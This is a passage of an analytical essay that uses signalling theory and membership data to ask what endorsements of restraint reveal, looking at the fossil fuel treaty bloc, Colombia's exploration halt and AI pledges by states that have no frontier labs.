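# Endorsing restraint without giving anything up: the fossil fuel treaty, Colombia's exploration halt and AI pledges by states without frontier labs

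## What a pledge of restraint costs and what it can tell others

The Fossil Fuel Non-Proliferation Treaty is a proposed international agreement to end new coal, oil and gas extraction projects and phase out existing ones. Governments have not yet negotiated it. Most of the governments that back it extract little of these fuels, so they give up little by supporting it. Colombia, a substantial producer, stopped signing new exploration contracts in 2022 but reversed that policy after its 2026 election.

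Artificial intelligence raises a similar problem. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, train the most capable models. Some governments elsewhere call for limits on those models. Whether American or Chinese officials have reason to take notice depends partly on what a government gives up by making such a call and what others can learn from it.

A producer state extracts or makes enough of a product to matter to the world total. A non-producer makes little or none, so it loses little by promising to stop. An endorsement is a public statement that supports a limit or treaty but does not itself bind the state. Costly restraint means giving up production, revenue or capability that the state could have had. For oil and gas, it often means refusing new exploration contracts, which grant a company the right to search an area and, usually, to produce what it finds. A frontier lab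 is a company or institute that trains AI models at or near the highest existing level of capability. A state without one may still host smaller AI companies, supply chips or machinery, or be a large market.

### When cheap talk informs

Economists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker gives up almost nothing by making it, whether or not they mean it. Such statements can still carry information. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) give the example of Sally, who knows her own ability, and a company that must choose between a demanding job for her and an undemanding one. If high ability would make her bored in the undemanding job and low ability would make her miserable in the demanding one, she tells the company the truth and it believes her. But if the demanding job pays better and the company cannot easily monitor her work, Sally wants that job whatever her ability. She would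 claim high ability either way, so the company learns nothing from the claim. Farrell and Rabin call a message self-signaling when the speaker wants the listener to believe it if and only if it is true.

Much diplomacy lies between those extremes, because governments want to look somewhat better than they are without inviting demands they cannot meet. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models this situation. A better-informed sender gives a message to a receiver, whose action then affects them both. In equilibrium, the sender reveals only a range that contains the truth.

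A vague pledge can be credible when an exact one is not. Suppose a government privately intends to cut its oil output by some figure between 0 and 100 per cent, and outsiders think every figure equally likely. It would like them to believe a figure 10 points above the truth, but no higher, since they would then plan around cuts that never come. If it announced exact figures, it would add 10 points, outsiders would learn to subtract 10, and it would then add 20, so the figures would not be credible. Two vague messages can be. Outsiders might take "a small cut" to mean anything under 30 per cent, or 15 on average, and "a large cut" to mean anything over 30, or 65 on average. A government that intends 20 would like them to believe 30, and 15 is nearer to 30 than 65 is, so it truthfully says "a small cut". In the standard version of the model, where each side's loss grows with the square of the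 distance from its ideal, a bias of 10 points allows at most two messages. If the government wants to exaggerate by 25 points or more, even two messages fail and outsiders learn nothing from what it says.

Listeners can also ignore talk altogether. Farrell and Rabin point out that this is always consistent with rational play, because a speaker nobody listens to has no reason to be informative, and there is no reason to listen to uninformative talk. They consider this an absurd prediction for people who share a language and have no reason to deceive each other. They argue that in practice listeners start from the ordinary meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

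A promise about future conduct must also be self-committing, meaning that the speaker has a reason to keep it if others believe it. Promises in the prisoner's dilemma fail both tests. Farrell and Rabin give the example of a joint project in which two partners get 7 each if both work hard and 6 each if both slack. If only one works hard, that partner gets 5 and the slacker gets 8. Each would like the other to believe "I will work hard", and each does better by slacking whatever the other does. Oil producers are often in this position, since each may gain from the others' restraint while it keeps pumping, so a bare promise from one of them to stop deserves little weight.

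### Paying for credibility

A state with a reason to bluff can still make itself believed by sending a costly signal. This is an act that a state would lose too much by copying if it were not serious about its promise. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways to send one. Leaders can sink costs by doing something expensive at the outset, such as mobilising troops, or tie their hands by committing themselves in public, so that audiences at home will punish them if they back out. Leaders who tie their hands lose nothing as long as they keep the promise.

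Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that sunk costs and tied hands differ in when the cost falls and in whether it depends on what the state does later. These two differences allow four combinations, of which the field had studied two. Quek named the others instalment costs and reducible costs. Instalment costs fall in the future whatever the state does, like the upkeep of a military base abroad. Reducible costs fall at the start, but the state can recoup them by doing what it said it would do. For example, a government that threatens war and builds bomb shelters recovers some of what it spent if war comes, because it can use the shelters.

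Quek then tested all four on 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Each participant read about a Country X that threatens war over territory, with a signal that costs it 0, 2 or 10 on a 0-to-10 scale. Participants rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

| Type of cost | When it falls | Depends on later conduct? | Mean rating, cost 0 | Mean rating, cost 2 | Mean rating, cost 10 |
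|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | At the start | No | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | Later | Yes | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Instalment | Later | No | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | At the start | Yes | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

For three of the four types, all but reducible costs, a small cost made a threat no more credible than no cost at all. Quek reads this as support for Fearon's conjecture that a half-hearted signal reveals how little the sender is willing to give up. In the sunk-cost experiment, 54% of those who read about a costless threat found it credible. The participants were members of the public judging threats of war by an imaginary country, so the results are weak evidence of how a foreign ministry would judge a promise to leave oil in the ground. But they give some reason to doubt that a token sacrifice is much more convincing than words alone.

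In *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied the four types to AI. They count licensing requirements for algorithms as sunk costs, continuing verification of AI systems as an instalment cost, and investment in more interpretable models as a reducible cost. They classify unilateral policy statements and votes in multilateral bodies as tied hands. But a vote ties a state's hands only if the state could later break its word and others would punish it for doing so. A government with no frontier lab that promises not to train frontier models will probably never be able to break that promise, so others will have no reason to punish it.

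A halt on oil exploration mostly imposes instalment costs. The state forgoes signing payments this year, then jobs, then royalties on fields that were never found. Quek distinguishes instalments that a state cannot escape from those it can stop paying, and notes that the escapable kind may need a further tie, such as a public commitment, before others count it in full. Colombia's halt was of the escapable kind because the next government could lift it.

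*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) calls the general difficulty "type shift". Signalling models usually treat a state's character as fixed, but elections and new officials change it, so a signal that was honest when sent may describe a government that no longer exists. The paper considers a possible future in which the United States alone has AI powerful enough to threaten other states' survival and wants to persuade rivals that it would not use it that way. Sunk costs would fail there even if governments never changed, because a state that secretly means to exploit its advantage gains more from keeping its rivals calm than a restrained state does, and will therefore accept any cost the restrained state accepts. A signal works only if its cost is worth bearing for a serious state but not for one that is bluffing. Patell and Guest see more promise in reducible costs, such as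 assets in escrow that the United States would forfeit if it broke its word, though they doubt the sum could be made large enough.

### The arithmetic of belief

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes the point exact. Take some invented figures. One state in five is serious about restraint, meaning that it would hold to it under pressure. An observer who knows nothing else about a given state puts the chance that it is serious at 20%. Now every state, serious or not, endorses a treaty. The observer's new estimate is the share of states that are serious and endorse, divided by the share that endorse at all:

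0.2 × 1 / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 1) = 0.2

The endorsements have not changed the estimate of whether a state is serious about restraint. The estimate would stay the same even if each state endorsed again every year, because serious and unserious states would do so equally often.

Suppose instead that some states take a costly step, such as turning away companies that want to drill. Of the serious states 80% take it, and of the unserious ones 10%. Then the estimate for a state that took the step is

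0.2 × 0.8 / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.08) ≈ 0.67

Suppose an observer thinks a state has a 20% chance of being serious about restraint, and that 80% of serious states would halt exploration but only 10% of unserious ones would. If the state halts exploration, the observer's estimate rises to about 67%, because serious states are eight times as likely to do so. If it doesn't, the estimate falls to 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.72), or about 5%. The money a state gives up matters only because it affects which states are willing to take the step. If a halt gave up little revenue, say because companies had already lost interest in the acreage, and 40% of unserious states took the step too, the estimate would rise only to one in three. If 80% of them did, it would stay at 20%.

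A promise not to extract oil is least informative when it comes from a state that has none. That state will extract nothing next year whether or not its government cares about the climate, so observers can fully believe the promise but learn nothing from it about the government's willingness to bear a loss.

Some non-producers do give something up when they pledge restraint. A state with undrilled offshore acreage, or with a funded plan to build a frontier lab, could become a producer, and a promise to stay out gives up that option. How much observers should infer from the promise depends on how much the option was worth. A non-producer can also promise to stop buying the product, financing its production or making equipment that producers need, and any of these promises can cost real money. In each case, the test is whether a government that did not mean the promise would have made it too.

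### Who signs, and what compliance proves

Compliance is a doubtful measure of a treaty, though diplomats and lawyers often use it, because non-producers score very well on it. Some scholars had found that states generally keep their agreements with hardly any enforcement, and had concluded that enforcement mattered little. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) compare this reasoning with that of a school board member who favours cuts to school music. She counts the mistakes at fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras now rehearse far less, and at fifteen in a rival district that has kept up its support. Both counts are low and about the same, so she decides that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras in her district may have switched to easier music. Similarly, states choose the terms of their agreements, and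 they seldom spend years negotiating ones they expect to break.

Downs and colleagues propose measuring how demanding a treaty is by its "depth of cooperation", meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. A simple model of a trade agreement shows why deeper treaties need stronger enforcement. Two countries each start with tariffs of 100 per cent. An agreement to cut tariffs by 5 per cent holds if a cheater can expect two periods of retaliation. As the cuts deepen, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty, so the retaliation has to last longer. Even the threat of permanent retaliation sustains a cut of only about 37 per cent.

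Downs and colleagues cite past treaties that seemed to change states' behaviour more than they did. The first Strategic Arms Limitation agreement, of 1972, froze American and Soviet launchers for intercontinental missiles at existing levels and let Moscow finish those it was building. Its successor cut launchers but allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, most of the cutbacks in emissions came before ratification. Downs and colleagues grant that some later arms treaties made deep cuts without provision for enforcement, but they answer that the Soviet system, whose behaviour supplied the baseline, had by then collapsed. This is a fair reply, but it makes their thesis hard to refute, because any estimate of what states would otherwise have done is open to dispute.

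Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, tested whether states comply with Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty because they signed it or whether those that signed would have complied anyway. The article obliges members to leave payments for trade and other current transactions unrestricted. After correcting for the conditions that lead states to sign, she found that the commitment itself did little to constrain them. Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, accept that selection is a real problem but reject her conclusions. They argue that a treaty can both screen and constrain, so evidence that it screens is not evidence that it fails to constrain. They also criticize her estimator for its strong statistical assumptions. Both papers concern states that had something to give up. A non-producer that joins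 a ban on production does not, so the depth of its commitment is zero and its perfect compliance should not be counted as a success.

### What a costless endorsement can still do

Endorsements by non-producers are almost no evidence of the endorser's willingness to sacrifice. They might still change what producers do in some other way, and advocates of such pledges usually have one such way in mind.

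The most tangible result a pledge of restraint can have is law, since enough willing governments can open negotiations without the main producers, and these can end in a treaty. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, writes that such institutions might influence states by creating commitments and by serving as costly signals. Both require membership to place some burden on members. A ban on extraction places none on a state with no oil. If the same treaty forbade members to finance extraction abroad, a non-producer with large banks would have to change its conduct, and producers might have to pay more for capital. Producers could still stay out, and a treaty generally does not bind states that have not joined it.

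Stigma works through reputation and does not need its target's consent. The political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink argued in 1998 that new norms spread in stages. Advocates win over a first group of states, and past a threshold many others follow, in part because they do not want to look like outliers. Endorsements from states that give nothing up count towards that threshold. But Finnemore and Sikkink also thought that some states matter more than others because the norm cannot achieve its purpose without them. For fossil fuels and frontier AI, those are the producers. Stigma also requires that a producer's leaders, voters or companies care what the endorsing states think of them.

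An endorsement may also commit a government to giving something up later. If a government has called for an end to new oil projects, its opponents can quote that call against it when it licenses a first offshore block or subsidises a gas terminal. This is Fearon's tied-hands mechanism on a small scale, and it makes endorsements by possible future producers more interesting than those by states with no prospect of producing. The size of the effect is doubtful. Quek cites Marc Trachtenberg's study of a dozen great-power crises, which found little evidence that fear of punishment by domestic audiences was crucial in any of them. Pledges on climate or AI attract less public attention than threats of war, so the penalty for dropping one may well be smaller.

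A pledge might still change what others expect. Some producers might be willing to stop if they thought that others would. Farrell and Rabin discuss a game like this, the stag hunt. If two hunters both go after the stag, they get 9 each, and if both hunt rabbits, they get 7 each. If only one goes after the stag, she gets 0, while the other has the rabbits to herself and gets 8. A hunter should therefore go for the stag only if she thinks the chance that her partner will do the same is above seven in eight. Talk could in principle raise her estimate that high. The game theorist Robert Aumann argued that it should not, because each hunter wants the other to go for the stag whatever she plans to do herself, so her saying that she will go for it is no evidence that she will. Farrell and Rabin acknowledge the argument's force but still suspect that talk would help a good deal. In either case,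 the talk that matters comes from the hunters. A bystander who announces support for stag hunting does not change the odds that either hunter will go after the stag, unless each has reason to think that the other listens to bystanders.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2016) studied pledges and expectations in the laboratory in *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations*. They were thinking of the Paris Agreement, under which each country sets its own climate pledge and others review its progress. Barrett (2015) remarked in slides presenting the project that, in theory, the review is itself cheap talk and should not affect behaviour. Earlier experiments, however, had found people sensitive to the approval of others.

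At the University of Magdeburg, 195 students played in groups of five. Each student held 5 black chips worth €0.10 apiece, 15 red chips worth €1 apiece and a separate fund of €19. Each chip put into the common pot paid €0.05 to every group member, so contributors always lost money on the chip itself. Contributions could also prevent a catastrophe in which every member lost €20. This loss was certain if the group gave 50 chips or fewer. Above 50 the risk fell steadily, reaching zero only if the group gave all 100. Each player would end with €24 if everyone contributed all their chips, but with €14.50 if everyone pursued only private gain.

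Group members first proposed a collective target, and the median proposal was adopted. Each member then pledged a number of chips, and the group contributed in two rounds. Players saw each other's choices after every stage, and neither the target nor the pledges were binding. In three of the four versions of the game, players also graded one another on the German school scale, from 1 (very good) to 6 (insufficient). They did this after the pledges in one version, between the contribution rounds in another, and at the end in the third. The fourth version had no grading. Because all four versions included pledges, the comparison shows the effect of adding this form of review to pledges, but not the effect of pledging itself.

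In every version, the average pledge fell short of the target and the average contribution fell short of the pledge. Review raised targets and pledges more reliably than it raised contributions. The largest effect came in the version with grading at the end, where contributions were 19% higher than without review and the average risk of catastrophe was 62% instead of 84%. Even that difference was only borderline significant (p = 0.112), and the other two kinds of review did not significantly change contributions.

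Individual players' behaviour gives the expectations argument a little more support. Just before contributing, players guessed how much the others would give, and earned €1 for a good guess. Players contributed about 0.77 of a chip more for each additional chip they expected the others to give on average, and about 0.31 more for each additional chip in their own pledge. Other people's pledges raised expectations but did not affect contributions in any other way. These are correlations within the game, since nobody assigned the pledges at random, but they fit the idea that some people give when they think others will. The 11 groups that collected at least 75 chips had pledged 91 on average, while the 6 that collected 50 or fewer had pledged about 75. A high pledge was close to necessary for a high contribution but far from sufficient, because many players promised a lot and gave little. One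 or two such players in the first round were usually enough to make a group fail, as the others then cut back.

Every player in this game had the same chips, so a pledge always concerned something the player could give or withhold. The experiment had no equivalent of a non-producer, which would be a player with no chips who urges the others to contribute. When players graded each other halfway through, they rewarded contributions and ignored pledges. At the end, if two players had contributed the same amount, the one who had pledged more got the worse grade.

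## The governments behind the fossil fuel treaty and what they produce

The proposed treaty would limit extraction and provide money for countries that cannot afford the transition away from fossil fuels. *COP31 deadlock on fossil fuels and finance*, a statement from the Fossil Fuel Treaty campaign, put the number of governments developing the treaty at 30 in November 2026.

Joining that group commits a government to very little, and for now a member can still sell drilling rights without breaking any promise. According to Fossil Fuel Treaty, participating countries are "showing their support" for an agreement and "demonstrating their willingness to cooperate". Its *Progress* page divides the work into five phases. Governments would obtain a formal mandate to negotiate in the third and negotiate for 12 to 24 months in the fourth. Monitoring, with a global registry of fossil fuels, would come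 in the fifth. The campaign hopes to advance the mandate at a conference that Tuvalu and Ireland will host in July 2027.

### Who has joined

Vanuatu called for a treaty in September 2022 and Tuvalu followed that November. Colombia joined in December 2023. By mid-2024 the bloc had 14 members, 11 of them Pacific island states. The other three were Colombia, Timor-Leste, and Antigua and Barbuda. The Bahamas, Pakistan, and Saint Kitts and Nevis joined next, and Cambodia became the 18th member in November 2025.

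The bloc still had 18 members in April 2026, when ten more governments sent observers to its ministerial meeting in Santa Marta, Colombia. By 18 November it had 30, the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı reported in *Fosil yakıt kullanımını sonlandırmak için uluslararası girişime katılan ülke sayısı 30'a çıktı*. The agency named Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, Guatemala, Panama, Nepal, Kenya and Ghana among the latest to join. It also reported that the 30 had signed the treaty, although no treaty text exists.

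It is uncertain whether the 30 still include Colombia. AsiaOne's *Coalition to move away from fossil fuels presses ahead without Colombia* (2026) reported, citing an Irish government statement, that Colombia's new government had left a different group. That group grew out of the Santa Marta conference, which 57 countries attended, and it discusses national plans without pressure to reach binding agreements. The treaty bloc proposed the conference but is a separate body, so Colombia could have left the group and stayed in the bloc. The member count does not settle the question, because the 18 earlier members and the six that Anadolu Ajansı named total 24, which leaves at least six other countries among the 30 whether or not Colombia has stayed.

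### What the members extract

The table gives rounded estimates of 2023 output for the 24 named members. Colombia's oil and gas output has fallen since then. Timor-Leste's last producing field shut down in 2025, so the table lists its output as zero.

| Member | Oil (thousand barrels a day) | Gas (billion cubic metres) | Coal (million tonnes) | Energy (exajoules) | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
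| Colombia | 780 | 11 | 60 | 3.5 | 0.66% |
| Pakistan | 70 | 30 | 15 | 1.4 | 0.27% |
| Ghana | 130 | 3 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.07% |
| Guatemala | under 10 | almost none | 0 | under 0.02 | under 0.01% |
| Timor-Leste | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| The other 19 | almost none | almost none | almost none | almost none | about 0% |
| All 24 | 990 | 44 | 75 | 5.3 | 1.0% |
| All but Colombia | 210 | 33 | 15 | 1.8 | 0.3% |
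| World | 96,400 | 4,060 | 9,100 | 521 | 100% |

Adding the three fuels together requires a common unit, here the exajoule, a measure of energy. A million barrels of oil a day for a year holds about 2 exajoules, and a billion cubic metres of gas about 0.036. Coal varies in quality. A million tonnes holds about 0.025 exajoules in Colombia, perhaps 0.013 in Pakistan, where much of it is low-grade lignite, and about 0.02 on average worldwide. For Colombia this gives

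0.78 × 2 + 11 × 0.036 + 60 × 0.025 ≈ 3.5 exajoules

and for the world

96.4 × 2 + 4,060 × 0.036 + 9,100 × 0.02 ≈ 521 exajoules.

The named members' share is therefore about 1.0% (5.3 / 521) with Colombia and about 0.3% (1.8 / 521) without it. If every national figure were a fifth too low, the shares would still be only about 1.2% and 0.4%.

Colombia accounts for two-thirds of the total. Without it, the bloc's share of world oil production falls from 1.0% to 0.2%, and its share of coal from 0.8% to 0.2%. Its share of gas falls only from 1.1% to 0.8%, because Pakistan extracts more gas than Colombia does.

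The members missing from the table could raise these figures, but not by much unless they are large producers. To double the total that includes Colombia, they would together have to extract as much energy as 2.6 million barrels of oil a day, nearly as much as Kuwait pumps.

Fossil fuel producers have been more willing to support wording weaker than the treaty's. At the COP30 climate summit in November 2025, more than 80 countries backed a "roadmap" for moving away from fossil fuels, including Australia, Brazil, Guyana and Norway, according to the International Bar Association's *Climate's coalition of the willing*. Health Policy Watch put that group's combined share of world fossil fuel production at 7%. A roadmap lets each country choose its own pace, while the treaty would rule out new projects.

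### Members that could still drill

A few members have oil or gas fields they could develop, and their conduct is better evidence of what membership means than the conduct of members with nothing to extract.

Pakistan joined on unusually cautious terms in December 2024. In Fossil Fuel Treaty's *The Bahamas joins bloc of countries* (2024), Romina Khurshid Alam, the prime minister's climate coordinator, said Pakistan was joining to analyse the proposal's pros and cons. She said the phase-out depended on adequate finance and technology. Ten months later, Pakistan received bids for 23 of the 40 blocks on offer in its first offshore licensing round in almost two decades. Pakistan had made no promises about licensing, but its membership has so far led to no obvious restraint.

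Timor-Leste has more at stake than any other member in proportion to its size. Money from past oil and gas production pays for most government spending, and the country has no producing field left. Common Dreams' *Two More Countries Join Growing Bloc of Nations* reported the country's September 2023 announcement that it supported a binding treaty. The government has nonetheless kept pushing to develop Greater Sunrise, a large gas field under the Timor Sea. In November 2025 it agreed with the Australian company Woodside to study building a plant in Timor-Leste to liquefy the gas for export. The government may be hypocritical, or it may be willing to accept a general ban with compensation but not to give up its main prospect alone, and its endorsement is consistent with either.

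Ghana joined too recently for a fair test. In June 2025, before it became a member, the government agreed with Tullow Oil and its partners to extend the licences for the country's main offshore fields to 2040, in return for up to $2 billion of further investment. Ghana's response to the next company that asks for acreage will be more informative. There is some sign that officials regarded joining as a real decision. In Fossil Fuel Treaty's *Coalition of countries call for Santa Marta Conference to recognise need* (2026), Ghanaian climate official Cedric Dzelu said the proposal would need approval from the Cabinet and then Parliament.

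Kenya produced no commercial quantities of oil in 2023 but has long hoped to develop discoveries in Turkana, a county in its north-west. A Kenyan company, Gulf Energy, bought the project from Tullow in 2025. At the April meeting, Kenyan energy official Esther Wang'ombe said that debt, energy insecurity and a lack of finance create pressure to expand production, and that countries needed an international framework to withstand it. If she is right, Kenya endorsed the treaty partly because it expects to face that pressure and wants help resisting it.

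Guatemala is the closest to a counterexample. In August 2025 it let the contract for its main oil field, inside a national park, expire. The field produced only a few thousand barrels a day, so the loss was small. Guatemala did this before it joined, so membership cannot have caused it, though both decisions may reflect the same government's preferences.

Fossil Fuel Treaty lists one larger producer among the campaign's supporters below national level, the State of California, which pumps more oil than Pakistan and Ghana combined. Although the state had already endorsed the treaty, its governor signed a law in September 2025 to allow up to 2,000 new wells a year in Kern County, the centre of its oil industry. California's leaders were worried about refinery closures and petrol prices.

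None of these governments has broken a formal commitment, because the bloc has not asked for any. At the April meeting, Imran Williams, Saint Lucia's director of finance, asked how members would track a phase-out and warned that otherwise some might commit to one "without any concrete evidence of that commitment". A rule against issuing new licences after joining would supply some evidence with little administrative work, and would probably also have kept Pakistan and Timor-Leste out.

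### What an alliance against coal power shows

The membership list suggests that governments join when they give up little by joining, but the pattern could have other causes, since small islands differ from large oil exporters in many other ways. Researchers have examined the question more carefully for the Powering Past Coal Alliance, which Britain and Canada launched in 2017. Its member governments pledge to close existing coal power stations and build no new ones, except where the stations capture their carbon dioxide.

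*Prospects for powering past coal* (Jewell, Vinichenko and colleagues, 2019) examines how much carbon dioxide the alliance members' pledges would avoid and how members differed from other countries. The pledges avoid only what the power stations would have emitted between their pledged closing dates and the end of their normal working lives, so a promise to close a station in 2030 avoids nothing if the station would have worn out by then. Measuring pledges this way applies what Downs and colleagues called depth of cooperation to power stations.

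On this measure, the pledged early closures would avoid 1.6 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. That is about 0.7% of the roughly 240 billion tonnes that the world's existing coal power stations were on course to emit over the rest of their lives.

The comparison of countries partly supported the explanation that members joined because it cost them little. Members extracted and burned less coal than non-members and had older power stations, which are cheaper to retire. But these differences did not fully account for membership. Members were also richer, and their governments were more transparent and more independent of private interests. Jewell and colleagues concluded that members faced lower costs and were better able to bear them. Members differed in both respects from the largest coal users, such as China and India.

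The alliance has since attracted some countries with much more to lose. Germany joined in September 2019, when it still got more than a quarter of its electricity from coal. The United States followed in December 2023 and South Korea in November 2025. This is good evidence that a voluntary alliance can broaden its membership. The 2019 estimate of avoided emissions does not include these later pledges.

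The newcomers' joining is weaker evidence that the club changed their minds. A German government commission had proposed an end date for coal power months before Germany joined, so Germany was announcing a policy already under way. South Korea's president had campaigned on closing coal power stations before his government joined. The American case also shows that a pledge may do little to bind the next administration. In 2025 the US Department of Energy began ordering coal power stations to stay open past their planned closing dates.

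In *Coal-exit alliance must confront freeriding sectors to propel Paris-aligned momentum*, Bi, Bauer and Jewell (2023) linked a model of the world's energy and economy to a statistical model of which countries join the alliance, so that a country's coal use affected its chance of joining and joining affected its coal use. They estimated a less than 5% chance that the alliance would eventually cover the whole world under the policies then in force. They also found that, because the pledge covers only electricity, steelworks and other factories in member countries may burn more coal when power stations burn less and the price falls.

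If a treaty limited extraction and its members produced less, prices would tend to rise, giving producers outside the treaty a reason to pump more. The present bloc accounts for about 1% of world output, so its cuts would not prompt much extra production elsewhere or noticeably reduce world supply.

The coal findings apply only partly to the treaty. Members of both groups have less to give up than the countries that stayed out. But the coal alliance's members were relatively rich, while the treaty campaign describes all 30 governments in its bloc as part of the Global South. Many European countries extract very little fuel and have not joined, so low output alone cannot explain membership.

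### Other reasons to join

The treaty's finance plans help explain why rich countries are absent. A wealthy state with no oil would lose no production under the treaty, but it would be expected to help pay for other countries' transitions. For a poor state with no oil, the treaty would cost little and might bring in money. States deciding whether to join therefore have to consider future payments as well as lost production, and many members may gain more than they lose.

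Members have been open about wanting support. At COP30, Cambodia's representative, Soung Sophorn, said that developing countries could not make the transition alone and asked for finance, technology and training (Basu 2025, *COP30*). At the April meeting, the bloc discussed a fund for the transition, a facility for resolving debts and a club of fuel importers and exporters. Malawi, then an observer, said that such finance would give it room to invest in clean energy. These endorsements can still be sincere, since a government can want a treaty because it would be paid under it, just as a coastal state can want one because it would be safer. But others can learn little from a likely recipient's endorsement about that government's willingness to make sacrifices.

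Exposure to climate damage is an equally plausible motive. Floods covered a third of Pakistan in 2022, according to the campaign, and Hurricane Dorian cost the Bahamas at least $3.4 billion in 2019. Tuvalu's climate minister, Maina Talia, called the issue "a matter of survival". That danger seems reason enough for the low-lying islands that started the bloc to demand an end to fossil fuels, whether or not they have offshore reserves of their own.

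This motive is hard to separate from having little to give up, because the same islands are badly exposed and have no oil. The most useful cases are exposed countries that produce fossil fuels. Papua New Guinea takes part in the same regional diplomacy as the Pacific members and also faces rising seas, but it exports liquefied natural gas. It was not among the first 18 members, although 11 other Pacific states were. This fits the explanation that states join when they have little to give up, but Kiribati and the Cook Islands, which export no fuel, were not among the 18 either. In the Caribbean, Guyana, which has become a large oil exporter, backed the COP30 roadmap but was also not among the 18.

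A third motive is diplomatic standing. Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, will host ministers from dozens of countries in 2027. Vanuatu led the effort to obtain the International Court of Justice's opinion on states' climate obligations, which the bloc now cites. The opinion found that fossil fuel production, exploration licences and subsidies may amount to internationally wrongful acts. Dzelu hoped that Ghana would be "a major African mobiliser" for the treaty. Such roles are valuable to a small or middle-sized state, and one with few fossil fuel interests can take them on without annoying a powerful domestic industry.

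These motives can operate together. Climate damage, money and prestige are reasons to join, while having no oil industry to give up removes a reason to stay out. On this view, many non-producers will stay out because nothing has prompted them to join, and many have. Few large producers will join, even if they are badly exposed to climate damage.

Colombia is the clearest exception. It was a substantial exporter of oil and coal when it joined, and its president had already stopped awarding exploration contracts. Having little to give up does not explain the decision to join, but the president's convictions explain it quite well.

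The absence of other large producers suggests that they see some risk in joining, perhaps because opponents could later quote the endorsement against them or because negotiations might produce real obligations. Without any such risk, Saudi Arabia or the United States could join for the good publicity and carry on drilling, as Pakistan has carried on licensing. Endorsement is therefore riskier for some states than for others, and a large producer's would mean more than Tuvalu's even before that producer changed any policy.

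### Starting with the willing

To the objection that its members produce little fossil fuel, the campaign replies that a treaty that waited for wealthy producers would never begin. UN climate conferences work by consensus, so a single country can block a decision, and Fossil Fuel Treaty argues that these producers have used this power for years. It argues that a group of willing states could instead write the rules first and let others join as politics and prices change.

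COP31 gave this argument some support. Governments left Antalya in November 2026 without adopting the summit's main decision, and the final draft did not mention fossil fuels. The campaign blamed the European Union and other rich parties, mainly over finance, which shows that oil exporters are not the only obstacle. A smaller forum would at least let its members agree on a text.

The campaign cites treaties on landmines, nuclear weapons and chemicals that damage the ozone layer as precedents. The landmine and nuclear weapons treaties began without the main countries that had those weapons. The ozone treaty is a poor precedent for a bloc of non-producers, because the United States, then the largest maker of the chemicals, took part in the negotiations and signed in 1987. The ozone treaty shows that producers can agree to stop making something profitable, especially when their companies expect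 to sell the substitutes.

A treaty among the states that already support it could be useful before any large producer joined. Members that might one day find oil would be legally obliged not to extract it, and a later government would have to withdraw openly before licensing a field. Importers could agree on what they will buy. Pakistan, for example, produces gas but also imports it in liquefied form, so it has some influence as a customer. The club of importers and exporters that the bloc has discussed might use that influence, although its members would need other suppliers or fuels.

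Protecting members from lawsuits would be harder. Juan Carlos Monterrey, Panama's climate representative, said in April that investor lawsuits prevent his country from stopping new fossil fuel projects. Many investment treaties let foreign companies seek compensation from a state before international arbitrators. Members of the bloc could agree to bar such claims against each other. But many of the companies that might sue come from countries outside the bloc, and an agreement among Panama, Tuvalu and Nepal would not remove their rights. Panama would have to renegotiate or leave its treaties with those companies' home countries.

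The treaty's effect therefore depends on whether the bloc can recruit large producers. So far its membership has grown much faster than its output. The six newcomers that Anadolu Ajansı named added less than a tenth of a percentage point to its share of world production. If Colombia leaves, the bloc will lose about nine times what those six added.

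## Colombia's halt on new exploration contracts and what it cost

Gustavo Petro became president of Colombia on 7 August 2022. He had promised during his campaign to grant no new oil and gas exploration contracts and to drop two pilot fracking projects. His government signed no new exploration contracts in its four years, although its ministers disagreed at first about whether it had made a decision.

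*The Petro government's big gamble on ending fossil fuel licensing* (Edwards, 2025) traces the dispute within the government over the halt. In October 2022 the deputy mines minister, Belizza Ruiz, announced that there would be no new exploration contracts. The finance minister, José Antonio Ocampo, replied that the government had made no such decision. The Brazilian Report (2022) reported that he wanted officials to project the balance of payments 12 years ahead before deciding. In January 2023 the mines minister, Irene Vélez, announced the halt at the World Economic Forum in Davos, and Kaieteur News (2023) quoted her calling it "a clear sign of our commitment in the fight against climate change". Some accounts date the halt from that speech, but BNamericas reported an official statement that still left room for future bidding rounds.

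Edwards found "no law, decree or specific policy" behind the halt. The National Hydrocarbons Agency awards Colombia's oil and gas contracts, so the government only had to stop awarding them. Petro called the halt a political decision at the COP28 climate summit in December 2023, according to the University of Navarra's *Colombia, al borde del declive petrolero por las políticas de Petro*. Congress never voted on it, so a later president could end it without a repeal. Petro's successor, Abelardo de la Espriella, promised to do so, according to Semafor's *Colombia’s new president wants to revive oil and gas sector* (2026).

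The informality also gave opponents an argument. In FEDe Colombia's July 2025 lawsuit, *Accion popular por la defensa de la seguridad y soberania energetica* (2025), the plaintiffs objected that the government had made the decision without technical studies or an estimate of its effect on public finances.

### What went on under existing contracts

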